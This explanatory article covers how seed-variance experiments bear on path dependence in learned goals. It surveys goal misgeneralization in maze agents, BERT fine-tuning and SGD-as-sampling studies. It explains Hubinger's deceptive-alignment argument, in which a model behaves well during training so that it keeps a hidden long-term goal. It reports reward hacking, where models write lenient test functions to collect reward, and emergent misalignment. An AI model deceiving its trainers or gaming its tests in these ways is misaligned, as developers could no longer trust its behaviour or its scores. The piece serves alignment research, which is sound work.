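# What random seeds can and cannot reveal about path dependence in learned goals

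## What is path dependence, and what does a random seed change?

In machine learning, path dependence means that a finished model depends on the path training took, not only on the data and the objective. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, study it because the path might determine which goal a model ends up with. A common test is to train the same network several times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), and compare the finished models. The amount they differ is called the seed variance. Some researchers interpret a large seed variance as a sign of path dependence and a small one as a sign that the path hardly matters. How well that interpretation holds depends on what the seed changes.

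### From initial weights to finished model

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as an image or text into an output. Training starts from random weights. The training program passes a small batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the outputs fall short of the objective) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, gradient descent, repeats for thousands or millions of steps. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the last copy is the finished model.

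Language models go through several such stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behavior through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

Path dependence concerns the differences between training runs that remain in the finished model's behavior. Runs with different seeds always pass through different sequences of weights, but that alone doesn't make training path-dependent.

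### What the seed controls

A random seed is the starting value from which a computer generates a long sequence of "random" numbers. The same seed produces the same sequence, and therefore the same training run, provided the rest of the computing environment stays the same (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022). In supervised training, the sequence determines the initial weights and how the data is shuffled. Depending on the setup, it also determines dropout (randomly silencing parts of the network during training) and data augmentation (randomly altering the examples, such as by flipping an image).

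Researchers can give each of these sources its own seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) varied initialization, data order and augmentation one at a time. With all three fixed, every run produced the same network. But when one initial weight was changed slightly, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 percent of their predictions after short training runs.

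Language-model pretraining shows a similar sensitivity. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for five 300-million-parameter models trained under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Two independent effects of that size would give a combined standard deviation of about 0.0105, so the effects do not simply add up. Varying either one seems enough to change the course of a run, though five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

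The seed does not control all the randomness in a training run. Low-level operations on graphics processors often run in a variable order for speed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that engineers cannot seed this variation but can switch it off, which reduced speed by roughly 15 percent with the library tested there. What the seed does control depends on the code, so "three seeds" can mean different things in different experiments. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffle, so all three runs in each group saw the training data in the same order. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models with code that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well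 as their order.

How much the seed matters also depends on which property is compared. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The benchmark scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, but the reasoning stayed in Greek in all three runs. How much accuracy varies across seeds is therefore a poor guide to how much another trait, including a goal, will vary.

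In reinforcement learning, randomness also comes from events in the environment and from the random actions an agent takes to explore. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, controlled every source of randomness for an agent learning the Atari game Breakout, then let the sources vary one by one, with five runs for each condition.

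| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Graphics-processor arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Random events in the environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |
| Sampling of past experience for each batch | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |

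(The environment condition had a low mean because it used a harder version of the game, which sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose.) Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the growing spread to small early differences that cascade, changing what the agent does, then what it experiences, then what it learns next. A new shuffle in supervised training normally rearranges the same examples, whereas a new seed in reinforcement learning leads the agent to gather different data, and only the environment's rules and the reward stay the same.

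### What the seed leaves fixed

A run's recipe is everything its developers choose except the seed, including the data, the stages and their order, the objective, and the settings. If the run has a curriculum, which is a deliberate, structured order in which data or tasks appear, that is also part of the recipe. All seeds in an experiment share the same recipe.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, put the division into a formula. They use "recipe" more narrowly, for the order, arrangement and composition of the training material once the corpus, the starting model and the budget are settled. The measured result of training under recipe r is

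Y(r) = μ(r) + ε

where μ(r) is the average result that the recipe would give over many runs, and ε is noise from the seed and the run, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Repeating one recipe with new seeds gives an estimate of σ. It gives no information about how far μ(r) would move under another recipe. That movement could be large while σ is tiny, or the reverse.

This division is easy to miss because people use the word "order" for both a shuffle and a curriculum. Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of arithmetic and algebra problems. Under random shuffling, each seed produces a different sequence, but every sequence mixes the two kinds in about the same proportion throughout. Under a curriculum that puts arithmetic first, every model sees arithmetic before algebra, whatever its seed. If that early emphasis has a lasting effect, it affects all the models, and a comparison between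 seeds will miss it. Systematic path dependence is dependence on features of the route that every seed shares.

A curriculum and a random shuffle of the same data can give different results. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three curriculum runs had used before their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained on it again. The ordered runs performed better than the shuffled ones. The cause is harder to isolate, because a curriculum tends to change several things at once. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, sorting text by linguistic measures also changed when the model was trained on each source of text.

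### What a learned goal is

None of the measurements so far concerns goals. A learned goal is what a trained system competently pursues, and researchers infer it from behaviour in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. The best-known example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

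Machine-learning researchers call such training underspecified because many different solutions fit the data equally well. These solutions differ only off-distribution, in situations unlike those in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, and the model need not want any of them or represent them internally. It must still have the abilities that the intended goal calls for, which excludes an agent that merely gets stuck. According to the paper, which of two equally good solutions training finds depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions over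 others) and on random effects such as initialization. Changing the seed can alter the random effects but not the biases.

Langosco and colleagues also give the inference a probabilistic form. Let τ be a record of the agent's behaviour in the new environment, and let p(τ | R) be the probability of that record for an agent pursuing reward R. They compare how well a mixture of such goal-seeking agents predicts τ with how well a mixture of aimless policies does. If the goal-seekers predict it better and the intended reward is nonetheless low, the agent has misgeneralized. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate goals:

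η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the prior weight on R. The answer can only be as good as the list of candidates. A CoinRun agent that runs to the right might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". Two seeds that look alike on one test could still differ on a goal that nobody thought to separate.

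### Hebbar and Hubinger's eight properties

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) gives the fullest account of path dependence in the alignment literature. It defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can significantly change how the final model generalizes. The paper divides the idea into eight properties, lettered A to H, each needing its own kind of evidence.

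| Property | The question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A. Variance across runs | How much do models trained with different seeds differ, in behaviour and inside? | Finished models from several seeds |
| B. Sensitivity to small changes in the setup | Do similar approaches with different implementation details give similar models? | Runs with altered setups |
| C. Distinct clusters | Where models differ, do they fall into a few types or along a spectrum? | Many finished models, from different seeds or setups |
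| D. Stability of clusters | Does a run settle into one type early, and return to it after a small nudge? | Checkpoints, and deliberate nudges to the weights |
| E. Predictive power of the mid-training model | Can one inspect a half-trained model and foretell the final one? | Checkpoints matched with finished models |
| F. Sensitivity to early interventions | Does a little adversarial training or human feedback early on change the result? | Runs with and without the intervention |
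| G. Survival of circuits | Do mechanisms learned early last, or do later ones replace them? | Analysis of the network's insides throughout training |
| H. Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which of two solutions training will favour without tracing the order of learning? | A predictive rule, tested against runs |

Seed variance is property A, and a large enough set of seeds also gives some evidence about C. The other six properties cannot be assessed from the finished models alone. Hebbar and Hubinger group the eight because they suspect a common factor behind them, but they "hypothesize without proof" that the properties are correlated.

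They also offer a simpler version with two questions. The first is how well a model's properties halfway through training predict its final properties, which they call consistency over time. The second is how well one training run predicts the result of another with slightly different settings, which they call consistency between runs. Placing training processes on a single scale from low to high path dependence assumes that the two kinds of consistency move in opposite directions, so that where early events decide the outcome, checkpoints predict it well and other runs predict it badly. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether this is true.

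If every CoinRun agent learned "go right" in the first tenth of training and kept that goal, a checkpoint from any later point would predict the final goal, and so would any other run. If the goal depended on some accident near the end of training, neither an earlier checkpoint nor another run would predict it. But consistency between runs and consistency over time need not go together. Seed comparisons measure the first, and they reveal little about the second unless we assume the two are linked.

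### Kirk's narrower definition

Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, calls training path independent when neither chance nor irrelevant details make much difference to the result. He grants that people may disagree about which details are irrelevant, but for his purposes he counts only data ordering and network initialization in supervised learning. This definition suits his argument about how pretraining affects fine-tuning.

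The definition of path dependence affects what a seed experiment can establish. Under Kirk's definition, a difference in outcome between seeds is path dependence. Under Hebbar and Hubinger's, it is evidence about one of eight properties, and conclusions about the others require further inference. Agreement between seeds means there is no path dependence in Kirk's sense, but it doesn't show whether a different curriculum would have produced a different model.

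The comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post contain the same disagreement. One commenter argued that training could reach the same end state from almost every random initialization, yet reach a different one after a simple early intervention, and called this path dependence in the relevant sense. Another agreed that this could happen but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path would make practically no difference under ordinary training. A third expected safety-relevant path dependence to come mainly from models whose behaviour influences their own training data, as in reinforcement learning. Kirk's definition sets this case aside.

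### Why alignment researchers care

Much of the interest in path dependence comes from an argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model and a well-intentioned one act identically during training, so the training data cannot determine which one results. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers which one training would produce under high and low path dependence, assuming in both cases that training is demanding enough for the model to fully understand what its developers want.

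With high path dependence, training runs can end in very different models, and the likelihood of each kind depends on how many steps lead to it and how much each step improves performance. Early on, a model acquires proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the intended goal, like "go right". Training might perfect these proxies before the model understands that it is in training, but Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because refining a proxy brings diminishing returns while learning about the world keeps improving performance. He thinks the model's understanding of the developers' aim will more likely become more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent could then replace the proxies with a pointer to that understanding, which takes many corrections to get right. Or it could turn the proxies into long-term goals, and the model would then perform well in order to preserve those goals through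 training. Hubinger thinks the second change is much simpler.

With low path dependence, similar runs converge on the same solution whatever happened early in training. Which solution that is depends on its general features, of which Hubinger considers simplicity and speed. A preference for simple solutions makes deception more likely, because the intended goal is specific and complicated, while almost any long-term goal will motivate good behaviour in training. A preference for fast ones makes it less likely, because a deceptive model must reason its way to compliance each time, but Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more. He concludes that deception is the likelier outcome under both high and low path dependence. After sketching the evidence, which included fine-tuning runs that generalize differently, "grokking" and Bayesian sampling, he leaned slightly toward low path dependence, but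 allowed that reality may lie between the two or combine them. His argument is a chain of plausibility judgements, and he calls it a simplified story.

Path dependence also affects what developers can do about a bad goal. Halfway through training, a model is simpler and perhaps not yet capable of hiding anything. Inspecting it then tells developers something about the final system if its important properties persist once formed, but may be useless if later training erases them. Comparing finished models trained from different seeds does not measure this persistence.

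Hebbar and Hubinger point out that if path dependence is high, one developer's safe result might not carry over to another who followed nearly the same procedure, unless the differences that spoiled the alignment also spoiled the model's capabilities and so could be noticed. Low path dependence would make such differences matter less. Getting the same model under ten seeds is only partly reassuring, because laboratories also differ in their data, code and order of training stages, and changing the seed tests none of those differences.

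## How much do learned goals differ when only the seed changes?

To measure how much learned goals vary across seeds, experimenters need many training runs, a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, and some check that the model is still competent in that situation. Few experiments meet all these conditions, and the most direct evidence comes from small agents in simulated mazes. Studies of language models mostly measure other things, such as accuracy, reliance on a shortcut, or how often a model misbehaves.

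### The original goal misgeneralization experiments

Langosco and colleagues produced goal misgeneralization in several games besides CoinRun. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In another game, the agent earned a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

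Another maze experiment tested whether an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line would follow colour or shape. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which the only way to the gem led through the red line.

All these experiments measured goals in the behavioural sense, because the agents stayed competent while heading for the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues add that the behaviour was consistent across multiple training seeds, but they give neither the number of seeds nor the spread between them. One freak run is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but we can't tell whether 2 or 20 seeds in a hundred would have turned out differently. Changing the training data had a much clearer effect. When only 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random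 place, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably in the test levels.

### A thousand maze agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the yellow line experiment and reported the missing variation across seeds. They first found a flaw in the original maze. The agent sees each level as a 64 by 64 pixel image, shrunk from 512 by 512. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20 percent of the time. The agent's apparent preference for the gem was therefore partly due to the gem being visible more often.

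Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze, always five squares by five, with larger objects in pure colours. It had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

In the main experiment they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and ran each one through the same 1,000 unseen mazes. They recorded two things:

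- Competence, measured by the average number of steps before the agent reached either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps and an agent moving at random took 96.
- Preference, measured by the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first.

Both are necessary, because an agent that wanders aimlessly will reach each object first about half the time, just as a competent agent with no preference would. Even an agent that pursues only one object will not score 100 percent, since it sometimes steps on the other object on its way. To measure how often this happens, the experimenters paired the yellow line with an invisible object. An agent heading for the line stepped on the invisible object first in about 20 percent of mazes, so they treated 80 percent as a full preference.

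They went on to train further batches with other targets and backgrounds. Within each batch only the seed changed.

| Agents | Training target | Background | Choice in the test | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yellow line | Textured | Yellow gem or red line | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
| The same 100 | Yellow line | Textured | Yellow gem or green line | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
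| 100 | Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split; many had no strong preference |
| 100 | Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |
| 512 | White line | Black | White gem or yellow line | Only one competent agent strongly preferred the gem |

The size of the seed variance depends heavily on which alternatives the test offers. The first two rows describe the same agents. When the test used a red line, they behaved almost uniformly, and from that test alone an experimenter might have concluded that the seed hardly affected the goal. When the line was green, their behaviour diverged, though most of them remained competent.

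### Why the agents split

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of the split to how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has full red, full green and no blue. An agent can find a yellow line by looking at the red numbers, the green numbers or both, and all three methods earn the same reward in training.

The test can distinguish agents that rely on different color channels. Against a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel, while a yellow gem shows up in both red and green. An agent that relies on green will therefore see the gem but miss the red line. If the line is green instead, the same agent can see both objects, and the hypothesis is that it goes for the line. An agent that relies on red would miss the green line and go for the gem.

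If this account is right, an agent's choice between a red line and a green line should predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that prefers the green line is probably using the green channel, so it should also prefer the gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second in a linear fit (R² = 0.56).

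Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter relationship, and some agents clearly didn't fit it. The agent trained with seed 8894 preferred the green line to the red line, but also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. They suggest that this agent had learned to prefer the line shape, with colour only a secondary preference.

The agents trained on a red line against black had no choice of channel to make, because the line appears only in the red channel, so the experimenters expected no goal misgeneralization. Yet when these agents faced a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so something other than the choice of channel must have caused the difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not explain this result.

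It is debatable whether these are differences in goals. By the behavioural definition they are, because equally competent agents headed for different objects. But an agent that cannot see the red line has not chosen the gem over it, so part of the variation in preference is variation in perception. This distinction makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict where an agent will go, but it matters for the argument about deceptive alignment, because nothing in the maze results indicates that any agent had a long-term goal to protect.

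The seed set both the initial weights and the mazes each agent trained on, and the experimenters did not vary the two separately. Both could have contributed to the split, so the result measures the combined effect of everything the seed controlled.

### One-of-a-kind agents

White has full red, green and blue, so an agent has more ways to detect a white line than a yellow one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the batch of 512 agents to search for rare outcomes. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, and recorded preference and competence each time. This gave 22 numbers per agent, which they searched for unusual agents using clustering, outlier-detection tools and simple sorting.

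The agent trained with seed 439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another, trained with seed 2875, navigated worse than a random agent when both objects were lines of a single pure colour. Two agents had no preference between the original white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. One agent had no colour preference in any test and did well in all of them.

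Among 22 measurements on 512 agents, some extreme values will occur by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Its preferences all lay between 45 and 50 percent, and they attribute the cycle to statistical noise.

Noise in the test cannot explain agent 439 in the same way. If an agent's true preference is p, the standard error of its measured preference over n independent mazes is

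√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is at most 1.6 percentage points when n = 1,000. A strong preference is many times larger than that. How often training produces such an agent is much less certain, because a single case among 512 runs is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

### Early evidence from language models

Experiments with language models had already shown large differences between seeds, though not in goals. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from one pretrained copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

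The 100 models were nearly interchangeable on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and on average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, whose examples separate a grasp of syntax from reliance on shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of the same words. It works often enough in ordinary data, but it fails when "The nurse thanked the pilot" becomes "The pilot thanked the nurse". The models' accuracy varied widely on sentences where this shortcut gives the wrong answer:

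| Type of sentence | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five types together | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

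A model that guessed would score 50 percent, so a score near zero means that the model applied the shortcut almost every time. Over the five types combined, even the best model did little better than guessing. The seed therefore determined how heavily a model relied on the shortcut, but no model mastered the syntax. Every model failed on passive sentences. Two related shortcuts also misled all the models, with accuracies of 1 to 14 percent and 3 to 24 percent. The models differed widely only on particular kinds of sentence.

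This experiment measured heuristics, which the researchers inferred from patterns of accuracy. A classifier that labels pairs of sentences has little opportunity to pursue a goal, but it resembles the maze agents in that the training data left several solutions open and the usual test could not distinguish them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle in many places that fit the data equally well, so small accidents determine where it ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) is consistent with this explanation, reporting that the shortcut-prone models and the better ones occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space.

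McCoy and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that found similar results on toy problems. In the first, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. Every network exceeded 99 percent accuracy on tests that resembled the training data, but on the new test where results varied most, accuracy ranged from close to 0 to over 90 percent. In the second, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on a task that required combining simple operations. Most failed when the combinations were new, but a small number succeeded.

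In *Underspecification presents challenges for credibility in modern machine learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained models under new seeds in several domains and with several kinds of input. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the retrained models could match each other on the ordinary test set and still perform differently off-distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured performance, and their results showed that the pattern was not limited to BERT or to grammar.

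The other project, MultiBERTs (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds. Its tests included Winogender, which checks whether a model matches pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point to visible outliers in the bias results. Such bias is a tendency in a model's answers, so it is closer to conduct than accuracy is, but it still isn't a goal.

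Models trained with different seeds can score differently on a test set even if they would have the same error rate on unlimited examples. In one experiment, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, then estimated how much of the spread in error would remain if the test had unlimited examples.

| Model | Standard deviation of error on the test set | Estimated standard deviation with unlimited examples |
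|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Most of the smaller model's apparent spread came from the particular examples in the test, while almost all of the larger model's spread reflected real differences between seeds. The experiment measured only accuracy, but the same caution applies to goals, because models trained from two different seeds may answer a few dozen questions differently and still have much the same underlying tendency.

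All these language models are old and small by current standards, and most of the experiments had them classify sentences. The experiments still show that models with equal test scores can differ greatly off-distribution, but they don't provide an estimate of how much the behavior of a current assistant or agent would change with its seed.

### Reward hacking in repeated runs

Work from 2026 examines behaviour closer to what concerns alignment researchers. Much of it deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking takes over during reinforcement learning. They trained Alibaba's open Qwen3 language models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate the solution but did not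 show the function, so a model could write its own lenient version and collect the full reward.

They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers were hacks. For eight recipes they trained the 4-billion-parameter model ten times each. They then split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group, m₁, to predict that of the other, m₂. The relative error was

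|m₁ − m₂| / m₂

The error averaged 23.5 percent over 100 such splits and all eight recipes. A median of five runs smooths out much of the difference between individual runs, so a single run is likely to be a poorer guide. A simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to ten runs of a smaller model did better, predicting the median onset with an average error of 11.3 percent.

The error varied widely around this average, depending on the recipe. It was 44.5 percent when the problems most prone to hacking came last and 8.8 percent when the easiest problems came first. It was zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, but that does not necessarily mean the runs agreed. The analysis assigns the final training step to any run that never reaches the threshold, so a recipe under which hacking rarely took over would also give an error of zero.

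The repeated runs of a recipe kept the problems in the same order, so the spread between runs excludes the effect of reshuffling them, which many other seed experiments include. Much of the remaining spread came from random sampling of the model's answers. When a hack is rare at first, chance determines how soon the model produces one, and training can then reinforce it.

This measures when a behaviour appears and reveals little about how much the finished models differ. Two runs in which hacking takes over at different times might both end up hacking on almost every problem.

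In one experiment from *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), runs with three different seeds ended with hacks in 50.8, 62.2 and 49.1 percent of answers to held-out problems. Another way of choosing which answers to audit kept the figure at or below 0.3 percent for all three seeds. Here this choice, which is part of the recipe, mattered far more than the seed.

None of this establishes what the models were pursuing. Training rewards exploiting the loophole, so a model might do it because it seeks reward, because it seeks to pass tests, or because training has reinforced a habit of writing lenient tests. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to put the model in situations where each predicts a different action, as the maze experiments did with colour and shape. Until then, the results show only that how often or when models hack varies between seeds.

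### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment looks more like a change in a model's general disposition. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples don't specify the answers to those questions, so in principle different runs could generalize differently.

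Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such differences by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the training steps are at each stage of a run. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Other language models scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harm. They wanted to find a run in which the model learned the financial advice at least as well as in another run but remained better aligned in general.

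No schedule gave a meaningful advantage. The largest gap between runs shrank as the evaluation grew, roughly as expected if the gap came mainly from having too few samples. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were all misaligned. Their scores measure a tendency to give harmful answers but do not identify a goal behind it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The paper suggests that artefacts of the data and the evaluation may account for part of the effect. The two findings are compatible, since a model's behaviour could depend strongly on details of the data and only weakly on the learning-rate schedule. But the data and the schedule are both part of the recipe, so neither finding shows how much emergent misalignment would change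 if only the seed changed.

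## Does disagreement between seeds prove path dependence?

The 100 BERT fine-tunings that McCoy and colleagues compared performed similarly on ordinary test questions but differently on HANS. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives this as his first piece of evidence for high path dependence, reasoning that something in the training dynamics must have been highly path dependent to produce such a spread. He adds that reinforcement learning can succeed on one run and fail on the next with an identical setup, and that researchers who rerun an experiment often enough can pick out a run that looks statistically significant.

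If only the seed differs between runs, a difference in the resulting models counts as path dependence under Kirk's definition. But Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment depends on a stronger claim, that what a model learns early on affects what it becomes later, so an early proxy can grow into a lasting goal. Differences between finished models don't show this. Many solutions may fit the data about equally well, and each run may reach one of them by chance, with no early step deciding which.

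### Training as random sampling

Imagine a procedure that fills a network with random weights, checks whether it classifies every training example correctly, and starts again from scratch if it doesn't. No attempt influences the next, so the procedure has no path in any interesting sense. Two people who use it can still end up with different networks. If it produces solution i with probability pᵢ, two independent runs disagree with probability

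1 − Σ pᵢ²

which is one half when there are two equally likely solutions.

Real training follows gradients, but it might reach each solution about as often as blind sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S perfectly. P_B(f | S) is the probability that random weights express f, given that they fit S. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) arrives at f from a random start. To make functions countable, they treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on a small test set.

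In the main experiment, a small network learned from 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits. It was tested on 100 more, for which there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers. Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times and counted how often each set came up. Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so to estimate the other probability they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a very wide network with random weights.

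The two distributions were very similar. The samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 percent of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96 percent under random sampling. In both, a few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability, and the two estimates for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The probabilities also correlated in tests with other kinds of network, with photographs of clothing and film reviews as data, and with several variants of gradient descent. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had earlier reported a similar match for networks learning Boolean functions.

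Hubinger counts this work as evidence for low path dependence, since the details of how gradient descent reached a solution seem mostly not to matter. But the work also offers another explanation for disagreement between seeds. If the sampling distribution spreads its probability over several functions, different seeds will find different functions, even if training involves nothing like one step building on another.

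But the match does not show when a run's outcome is settled. P_SGD averages over starting weights, and Mingard and colleagues describe it as a measure of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training arrives at f. Even if the starting weights determined the result of every run, the averages would still match as long as the basins had the right sizes.

A factor of ten is also a wide margin for questions about goals. Suppose random sampling predicts that two goals are equally likely. If training made one ten times as likely as the other, that goal would appear in 91 percent of runs instead of 50 percent.

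The match may also not extend to goals that some seeds learn and others don't. Mingard and colleagues explain the match by differences of many orders of magnitude in how much of weight space each function occupies, which outweigh other influences on training. When they randomized 20 percent of the training labels, which weakens this bias, the match became much worse. The functions common to both samples made up 99.3 percent of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3 percent under gradient descent. If two goals each appear in half of all runs, training doesn't favor one over the other by orders of magnitude, so the explanation applies less well to them.

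All these tasks had only two possible answers, and the test sets had at most 100 examples. Larger test sets are impractical because doubling the size roughly squares the number of samples needed. The experiments also trained small networks from scratch, so they don't show whether fine-tuning a pretrained model like BERT resembles random sampling.

### Two processes with the same spread

A toy example shows why counting outcomes across seeds cannot establish whether training is path dependent. Suppose a model can end up with goal A or goal B, and consider two ways training might lead to one or the other.

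In process 1, nothing favours either goal until the last few steps, when a chance event picks one with equal probability.

Process 2 is a Pólya urn, a standard example of a random process that reinforces itself. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same colour. After 99 draws the urn holds 101 balls, and the model gets goal A if most are red and goal B if most are blue. If the first ball drawn is red, two of the three balls are now red, and the chance of a red majority rises from 50 to 75 percent. The last draw adds one ball to a hundred, so it rarely affects which colour has the majority. Training might work like this if a slight early lean toward "go right" earned reward, and the reward strengthened the lean.

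Both processes give A about half the time, so they would look the same however many seeds were run. To distinguish them, an experimenter can fork each run by saving a checkpoint halfway through and continuing training from it twice, with fresh randomness each time.

| | Two separate runs agree | Two forks from the midpoint agree |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Process 2 | 50% | About 95% |

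Forks of process 1 split between the outcomes again, because the midpoint contains no information about the outcome. Forks of process 2 mostly follow their parent, because the urn is usually lopsided by the midpoint. If the experimenter had forked process 2 after the first draw, the forks would have agreed only 63 percent of the time.

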